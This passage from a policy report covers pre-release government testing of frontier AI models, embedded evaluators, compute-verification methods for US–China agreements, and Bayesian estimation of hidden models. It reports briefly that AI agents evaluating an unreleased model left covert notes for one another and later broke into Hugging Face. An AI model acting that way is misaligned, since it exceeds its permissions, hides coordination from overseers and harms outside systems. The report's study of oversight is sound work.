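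The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 3 August an official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House briefed companies the next day. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The threshold for coverage is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the framework is not.

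Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Several offices will share the review.

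Axios also reports that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. It is unclear whether this limit would cover all use by the company's staff or only use of the copy under review. If it covers all use, a company would lose up to 30 days of work by its best model, which would give it a strong reason to submit late or not at all. But the limit would also restrict internal deployment, which many earlier governance proposals overlooked, according to Nolan.

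The arrangement has critics on both sides of the debate over regulation. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, which objects that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute raised the risk of favouritism, telling The Register that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, since the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview came out.

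The order doesn't require the government to publish results, so outsiders can't tell which models it has tested under the framework or how they scored. The framework may help officials with the right clearance, but it has given everyone else little information on which to base an estimate.

The timing would have worked well for Mythos Preview. If its partners got access on 17 March, three weeks before the announcement, a 30-day window would have opened on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's staff at large received the model. But much of that advantage would have disappeared if Anthropic had waited until the model was nearly ready for its partners, as officials now prefer. For a model that goes straight from staff to the public after two to four months, a 30-day window opens after staff have had it for one to three months. For OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, the window does not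 open until OpenAI plans to give the model to someone.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview revealed

METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, giving only a minimum because its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

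Outsiders learned from this result that the model could often finish two days of skilled work by itself, and that it was too capable for one of the field's main measures. The result came 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model and 31 days after the announcement, but a month before the public could use Fable 5. Anyone using it to estimate what Anthropic had in May would have needed to add about 2.8 ECI points for 73 days of progress at the recent public rate, and more if Anthropic's internal work had accelerated.

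AISI's results show how much performance can differ between versions of a model with the same name. AISI ran its simulated network attack ten times with each of two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version completed the attack three times, and the later version completed it six times. At those rates, if attempts are independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once 66% of the time with the earlier version and 94% of the time with the later one.

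Ten attempts are too few to establish that the later version was twice as good. If both versions had the same true success rate, the later one would still score at least three more successes by chance more than 10% of the time. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts, and readers can reduce it by checking whether scores on other tests also rose. An analyst should record which version a tester used and when, because a score of three in ten would have been a poor guide to the model that partners used later.

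Neither organisation could have produced these figures without Anthropic's help. Without the figures, the public would have had only Anthropic's system card and the partners' accounts, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting the model as powerful enough to justify a restricted release. In this case, the independent results supported Anthropic's claim.

### Models that nobody plans to release

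The America First Policy Institute argues that the order has a loophole. The government's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that intends to keep a model for itself never has to start the process. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but the institute finds it unclear whether this gives the government any access, or at what stage. It wants disclosure to begin when a model scores at least as high on the classified test as the best other model available inside the company, even if training hasn't finished. It proposes three ways to do this.

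The first option is to extend the voluntary framework to undisclosed models. The agencies could do this quickly by interpreting "under development" to include access. A company that already cooperates might agree, particularly if officials let it keep using the model during the test. But the proposed trigger needs refining. Anthropic kept training Mythos Preview while its staff used it, so every improved snapshot could require a new submission unless the agencies set a minimum improvement. Officials can run the classified test only if they know that the model exists, but letting the company run it would allow its engineers to train towards the answers.

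The second option is for the President to require top companies to hand over covered models, or models likely to be covered, as soon as they reach that level. A requirement would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate. Officials would still need to know which companies to ask, and the institute names Safe Superintelligence as a developer the government has no visibility into. The order itself can't authorize a mandatory licence, and the institute doesn't identify the legal power a President would use to compel access. Giving copies to several agencies would also give thieves more places to steal the model from, unless officials tested it on the developer's premises.

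The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for mandatory outside tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei compares this to aircraft inspections, which take place before the product ships. Tests at that stage would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

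The third option is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The President could require these reports or leave them voluntary. They could include test scores, vulnerabilities and the computing power devoted to undisclosed models. This is the cheapest option, and it would add federal recipients for the summaries that state laws already require. But the figures would come from the developer, so reporting would lack the main advantage of testing.

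A sensible combination would have officials use monthly reports to learn which models exist and decide which to test. They could reserve compulsory access for cases where a report is missing or implausible. All three options rely on a test of hacking ability, so they could miss a model that is far ahead only in AI research. But the institute recommends similar tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models are advanced enough in those areas.

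The institute is an advocacy group that supports the administration's approach to AI. The order's text supports the institute's argument about its wording, but the argument about untrustworthy employees is weaker. The institute claims that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps" up to half of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. If half were, nearly every foreign researcher would be an unvetted Chinese national.

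The export controls of June 2026 showed that the government can act quickly against a model it knows about. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. He had reportedly learned that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the models, including that of its trusted partners. On 26 June the Commerce Department let specific partners and their foreign employees use the models again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

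The controls restricted access to two named models and gave the government no new information about any others. According to the institute, some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If so, the controls could have barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from using the older model but not the better one. The episode also shows why testers need the version with safeguards. Testing Fable 5 before release might have revealed the weakness, but the order was only a week old when the model launched, and its framework did not yet exist.

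### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, the largest American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House issued an executive order on the subject alongside the accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

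The attack on Hugging Face is the best argument for continuing access. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers have traced it to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The attack came in July, so an evaluator with access to that repository would have had about two months to notice the notes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it.

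Anthropic's first appointment was the consulting firm Accenture, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is therefore a poor fit for the standard a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

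Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with other organisations. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It also wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

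In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says METR's team has six people and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can't review everything at a frontier developer, but they could answer the questions that matter most for an estimate, such as which model is best, when staff first used it and how it scores.

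OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about the Accord is plausible and hopes this first phase will lead to employee-level access.

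Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Even an evaluator with access to the building will learn much less if employees say only what managers have approved.

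The Accord's auditors may have a narrower job. At a meeting on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December they would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies also promised controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could confirm that such controls exist without measuring how capable the models are.

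Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a more useful design, in which evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. For estimating the capabilities of unreleased models, a suitable claim would be "no internal model is more than three ECI points ahead of our best public one". An evaluator with access to every internal model could check this claim and publish a yes or no without revealing trade secrets.

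### Who can refuse

All the American and British arrangements described here depend on the developer's consent, and METR is unusually frank about the effects. Companies in its pilot could leave at any point before approving the use of their unpublished information, and METR would not have disclosed their participation. Four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether any others withdrew. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them, so an analyst can't use its report to determine which company is ahead.

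A legal requirement would reduce this dependence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding, and Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Until such a requirement becomes law, a company can stop cooperating when its results become embarrassing or its best model becomes too valuable to show anyone. Refusal by a company that had cooperated before would be informative, but a company that never joined, such as Safe Superintelligence, gives no such signal.

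An American or British law would not help with a developer in China. American and British testers have had to wait for Chinese companies to offer their models to outsiders, and the American framework excludes open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Allied governments can arrange tests across borders, as AISI's work on American models shows, but Axios reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the framework. The Chinese government is very unlikely to let American officials test its companies' best unreleased models without getting something comparable in return.

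## Verifying an agreement between rival states

A government might let a rival examine its unreleased models if it got the same access in return, and an international agreement could arrange this exchange. Two states might agree to limit the size of training runs, test every frontier model for certain dangers, or tell each other which models they have. Each would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

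Verification has to establish that every large use of computing power a state declares is what the state claims, and that there are no large uses it hasn't declared. If both are true, no large training run has gone undetected. The inspected state must also be able to prove this without revealing its models' weights, data or methods, which a rival could use to copy the models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes accounting for computing power because it is easier to track than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. The scheme is meant to detect large uses, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It may therefore miss smaller ones, such as a spy agency running a few copies of a finished frontier model.

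### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims, each of which guards against a different way of cheating:

1. **Declared uses are accurate.** Checking this catches a state that trains a frontier model and records the work as weather forecasting.
2. **Declared uses have the required properties.** This catches a state that openly declares a model that breaks the rules and hopes nobody notices.
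3. **Declared sites have no undeclared uses.** This catches a state that leaves a training run out of a data centre's records.
4. **No undeclared sites exist.** This catches a state that trains the model in a data centre missing from its list.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch a false record 90% of the time but a hidden site only 40% of the time, it would build the hidden site, and the whole system would be only about 40% reliable. It could also combine several small violations, each below the level inspectors look for. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each claim at half the size of the violation the agreement is meant to prevent.

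Satellites and chip tracking, which need no access to a site, mostly help verify the fourth claim. Under an agreement, inspectors would also count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Verifying the other three claims depends almost entirely on the inspected state's cooperation.

If inspectors could confirm all four claims, they would know about every large model the rival had trained, including those it never meant to release. Under a narrower agreement, a state can prove how it trained one particular model by having inspectors confirm only the first two claims, without opening the rest of its data centres.

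### How inspectors would check a data centre

The data centre first logs the code, data and settings for each job and, for a training run, snapshots of the model at regular intervals. At the end of each day it puts the records through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and gives the other state only the fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the file, but changing a single character of the file would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors who later ask for a record can therefore tell whether anyone has altered it. A false record also gets a valid fingerprint, so this check doesn't show whether the record was true to begin with.

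To find false records, inspectors can re-run a sample of the logged work. They choose segments at random after receiving the fingerprints. For each segment, the developer supplies the starting snapshot, code and data, and a separate computer repeats the work. The result should closely match the next snapshot in the log, but it may not match exactly because chips can round numbers slightly differently between runs.

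Both states have to trust the computer that does this, so neither can use its own. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of a small cluster. The inspecting state supplies and guards the chips, so it knows they run the test correctly. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets through only an agreed amount of information, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Another problem, which needs research, is that a developer might prepare a record that passes the re-run even though the original work never took place. Inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

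Compute accounting adds up the computation used by verified jobs and compares the total with what the data centre's chips could have done. The data centre passes if too little computation is left over for a violation. The hard part is estimating what the chips could have done, because that depends on how efficiently a skilled developer could have run them.

Inspectors can check the logs against power meters and other sensors. If a log shows 10,000 chips standing idle for a week while the site draws full power, the log is incomplete. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that analysts could reasonably estimate a site's operations from its energy use, but that rough measurements might reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from other work by power use alone if a state was trying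 to fool them. They think it might be possible if inspectors briefly had access to the code, because they could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of job.

Network taps record a random sample of the data that passes between servers, which reveals much more about a computing job than its power use does. Taps also carry a much greater risk of exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues want both states to use the same simple, openly published design, scan every device, take some apart at random and keep them all off the internet.

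Inspectors could also restrict the network instead of reading its traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to customers but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when thousands train one model. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and the method probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment. It works well for enforcing a ban on large training runs, but is no use in a data centre where the agreement allows training.

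Chip-based attestation could give the most detailed evidence. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could issue a certificate, signed with a secret key inside the chip, recording which code and data the chip used and which model resulted. Chips could also attest to their location by replying to signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that reaches the server within a millisecond of the original signal must have come from less than 150 kilometres away.

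A limited, open-source version of workload certificates already exists, and Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the security features such certificates would need. But these features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, about the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

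A separate security processor attached to an existing chip might avoid that expense. In one design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), the processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Its casing destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

Some of this work needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, check wiring and interview staff. Governments can also reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement. A state might stop its engineers from contacting a foreign inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal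 they are.

The table summarises what each mechanism offers. The readiness column relies mainly on reports from 2024 and 2025, but little seems to have changed since. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | Access it needs | Readiness in 2026 |
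|---|---|---|---|
| Logs with commitments | Nobody has changed the record | Fingerprints of all records; full records for spot checks | The cryptography is mature; states have no agreed logging system |
| Re-running a sample | The logged work took place | Snapshots, code and data inside a trusted cluster | Trusted clusters and tests for faked records still need development |
| Compute accounting | How much computing power remains unexplained | Chip counts, verified logs and meter readings | Estimates of true capacity are still too uncertain |
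| Power and other sensors | The site's activity fits its logs | Devices inside the data centre | Basic meters exist; reliability against deception is unproven |
| Network taps | The data traffic fits the logged jobs | Devices on the connections between servers | Devices and methods of analysis still need development |
| Chip attestation | Which code, data and model a chip used | Secure new chips or added processors | Limited versions exist, probably too weak against a state |
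| Inspections and interviews | Chip numbers, wiring and what staff are willing to say | Entry to sites and time with employees | Could begin at once |

### A site that accounts for 97% of its computing

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s, which can perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, as calculated earlier. Inspectors verify logs that account for 97% of this. The remaining 3% is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 40% of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The entire site could perform that much in less than three days, or 3,000 of its chips could do so over the full 90 days.

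If the logs and the capacity figure are accurate, nobody used this site during those 90 days for an undeclared training run as large as GPT-4's. The result would be very reassuring for an agreement that banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, because the unexplained computation is only 8% of that limit and the site would need about three years of similar gaps to reach it.

The capacity figure deserves more suspicion than the 3% gap in the logs, because a small error in the assumed efficiency of the chips would leave more computation unexplained. The figure assumes that the chips achieve 35% of their theoretical speed. If the developer could reach 40%, the site could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and almost 5 × 10^25 of that would be unexplained, enough to train GPT-4 more than twice.

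Gaps also add up across periods and sites. Three successive periods like this one, or three such sites in one period if the developer could train across all of them, would leave enough unexplained computing power for a run of GPT-4's size. Reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP in one period would take 13 sites. Inspectors would therefore need to keep a running total for the whole country, even if every site passed its own check.

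The result provides very little information about capability. GPT-4 finished pretraining in about August 2022. If the compute needed for an equally good model has since fallen threefold a year, the slowest of the published estimates, a developer could have matched it in August 2026 with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The unexplained 3% would be enough to do that more than 30 times. A developer could also use that compute for post-training to improve a model it already has, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

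The remainder could also be used to run a model that the inspectors already know about. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the remainder would be enough to process about 40 trillion tokens. That could be a great deal of undeclared research or hacking.

The logs could also be false. To hide a run of GPT-4's size, the developer could use the unexplained 8 × 10^24 FLOP and falsify the records for another 1.2 × 10^25, or about 4.5% of the logged work. If the log were divided into 100,000 equal segments and inspectors re-ran 65 of them chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run all 65 in less than six days. However, the calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which nobody has yet shown.

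### Testing a secret model

Inspectors can verify a limit on training compute without learning how capable the resulting model is. But to verify a claim about capability, someone has to run the model. The developer won't hand it over, and the testers don't want to reveal their questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them.

Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent chips, could in principle satisfy both. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

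1. The two sides agree on a test program and examine its code.
2. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the testers supply the encrypted questions. Only the agreed program can decrypt them, and only inside a protected part of the chip.
3. The program checks the model against the fingerprint in the training log, so that the developer can't substitute a weaker one.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, with a digital signature that shows where the result came from.

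According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AISI has already used existing versions of Confidential Computing in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. The pilot is evidence that a willing company and a friendly government can run such a test, but much weaker evidence that the United States and China could. Each would have to assume that the other's intelligence services would try to break the protection, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Two rival states would probably do better to run the test on a trusted cluster that they guard together, if they could agree to build one.

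It is difficult to decide how much to tell the developer about the test questions. Hiding them may make the developer worry that the testers will use them to extract secrets, but revealing them makes cheating easier. Limiting the output to a pass or a fail helps protect secrets, but it also deprives the testers of details they would need to interpret a surprising result. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trusted might one day examine the model thoroughly and report only its conclusion. Two governments would find it hard to trust such a system in a year when an AI company's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

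Even a secure test measures only the properties its questions cover. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation so immature that many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify, no matter how good the hardware becomes.

Baker and colleagues list a possible rule that would require a state to give other countries access to its best-performing models. This rule would be especially useful to anyone estimating a rival's hidden lead. To verify compliance, testers would have to examine every large model in the logs and show that the state had no better model in reserve. They could then publish the highest score without revealing which model achieved it. The agreement would also have to specify when an updated model counts as a new one. AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview suggest how much an update can matter.

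### How soon this could work

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three groups according to whose cooperation each one needs. National technical means, which a state can use without permission from the state it is watching, include satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Hardware-dependent methods rely on chips that report their location or any prohibited use. Wasil and colleagues conclude that no single method is reliable but that several together could compensate for one another's weaknesses. They add that the hardware methods in particular may need more research and are unproven in practice.

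The Oxford Martin School's report on verification concludes that it could be feasible within a few years if states made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, think that most of the technical methods need years of research. They still judge many agreements to be verifiable even if states need them very soon, because a government can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into its data centres.

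The main disagreement is over how far inspectors can replace technology. Wasil and colleagues think that data-centre inspections could probably not detect unauthorised training unless the chips also kept some record of their activity. Scher and Thiergart mostly propose restricting what the chips can do, for example by slowing the connections between them. Their case is convincing for counting chips and enforcing a ban. But if an agreement lets both sides keep training and only requires them to disclose what they have trained, inspectors need logs they can trust, which more visits won't provide.

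The optimistic estimates of development time count from when the work starts. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years. Two years later, Shih and colleagues were still calling for research on mechanisms that both countries could trust. A government that wants the option of an agreement in 2029 has good reason to pay for that research now, even if it doubts that an agreement will ever be reached.

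### Objections

Governments may regard foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, in which the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and inspectors worked under constant escort. An AI agreement could also exempt small data centres, which would spare most companies and universities. The nuclear comparison is limited, though, because a large data centre, unlike a missile base, may hold the private data of millions of customers.

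Spying is a more serious worry, because sensors and taps could contain hidden functions. Shared designs, random dismantling and a ban on internet connections would make this harder, but Baker and colleagues admit that these precautions would be difficult to carry out. A single failure could also do permanent damage, because copying a model's weights gives a spy the model itself, while inspecting a warhead gives an inspector only information about it. States are therefore likely to accept chip counts and power meters long before they accept network taps.

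Some proposals would also shift power from one state to another. Chips could be designed to block prohibited work, or to slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. Alternatively, the inspected state could issue its own licences while the other side watched, so the other side would still get the information but would have no veto.

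Time may also be too short, because any fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models as training methods improve. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't prevent this indefinitely. They see its purpose as monitoring the frontier so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could begin with interviews, inspections and their own intelligence, and add technical methods as they become available. This order is sensible, but the early methods are weakest against a well-organised state where few people know about the hidden work.

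The lack of political will is the hardest objection to answer. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders are committed to an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries don't need trust and that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Verification exists because rivals distrust each other, so this is a good answer to people who think rivals can't cooperate, but it doesn't help if one side would rather race.

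Opinion could change. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Baker and colleagues think an AI disaster or near miss could lead states to cooperate quickly, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks. But if governments wait for a disaster before they develop verification technology, they will have to begin with the weakest methods.

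Some American officials may also hope to do without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement might be unnecessary for a while if export controls preserved the American lead and nobody could steal the leading models. The US could then control the frontier through its own laws. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion, described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up. If he is right, neither government has much reason to accept limits yet.

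### Where diplomacy stands

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the US and China agreed on two modest measures, a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

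Neither measure involves verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid misunderstandings. They require no limits, so an inspector would have little to check.

The incident channel also needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that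 the channel was still not operational in mid-November and that the governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

A channel of this kind could still help an analyst, but each government would decide what to share. A state with a secret model would have strong reason not to report an accident that revealed the model's existence.

The planned exchange on testing is more relevant to verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two governments can't verify each other's test results until they agree on what the tests measure, so sharing these practices would be a useful start even if neither tested the other's models.

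Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be very hard to verify by the methods described here, because the number of chips a country is running does not show whether an officer or a machine orders an attack.

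According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said the next day that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). It is unclear whether the formal exchange promised for November took place, and verification does not appear to be on the agenda.

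American chip policy may affect a future agreement more than the talks do. Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring becomes easier when the world's AI chips are in fewer countries, because fewer governments have to take part. But on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent says China is already ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may buy while it tries to develop its own. If it succeeds, more of its computing power will come from factories whose output American officials can't count without China's consent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

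## Combining the evidence and acting on an uncertain estimate

Until rival states let inspectors into each other's data centres, analysts have to judge unreleased models from release dates, chip counts, documents, rumours and what developers admit. These sources often disagree. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, offers a more disciplined way to combine them than simply believing the most vivid one. For each piece of evidence, the analyst asks how likely it would be if a suspicion about a model were true, and how likely if it were false.

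### Combining several clues

The procedure has five steps:

1. State a hypothesis that later events could prove wrong. "The rival is secretly ahead" is too vague. "On 1 December 2026 the rival had a model at least six months ahead of its best public one" is precise enough.
2. Choose a starting probability from past cases, before looking at the new evidence.
3. For each observation, estimate its probability if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false.
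4. Divide the probability if true by the probability if false. The result is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is irrelevant.
5. Convert the starting probability to odds, multiply by all the ratios, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose an analyst starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. GPT-4's seven-month delay is the only reasonably well-dated one longer than six months, but a much lower starting figure would be hard to defend because outsiders know least about the longest delays. The analyst then learns four things. The percentages in the table are invented, and in practice most would be informed guesses.

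| Observation | Probability if the hidden model exists | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has released nothing for five months, after a release every two months | 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| The rival's new data centre has started running | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 25% |
| Three news sites describe an "incredible" internal model, all relying on one engineer | 40% | 20% | 2 | 40% |
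| Two former employees know of no such model | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 25% |

The three news reports count as one observation because they share an origin. An analyst who counted each separately would double the odds three times instead of once and reach 57% instead of 25%.

Observations can also share a cause. If the rival stopped releasing models because its engineers were busy moving to the new data centre, the pause and the new building would tend to appear together even without a hidden model. Multiplying their ratios would then overstate the evidence, so it is safer to estimate one ratio for the pair.

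A reliable chip count that rules out such a model should outweigh everything else in the table, however impressive the rumours.

The final 25% is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, so an analyst should change the doubtful ones and see how the estimate changes. If a five-month pause is just as likely without a hidden model as with one, its ratio falls to 1 and the final estimate to 14%. Two analysts who disagree can also compare their tables line by line, which is usually more productive than arguing about whether the rival is ahead.

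### When a search finds nothing

Return to the starting probability of 10%, and suppose that the only new fact is that a search for the hidden model found nothing. If the model existed, the search would have found it 60% of the time and missed it 40% of the time. Assume also that the search never raises a false alarm, so it always finds nothing when there is nothing to find. The new probability is

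**(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4%.**

If the search would have found the model only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8%. Silence means little where collection is weak. An analyst who started out more suspicious should stay more suspicious:

| Starting probability | After silence, if collection finds 60% | After silence, if collection finds 20% |
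|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% |

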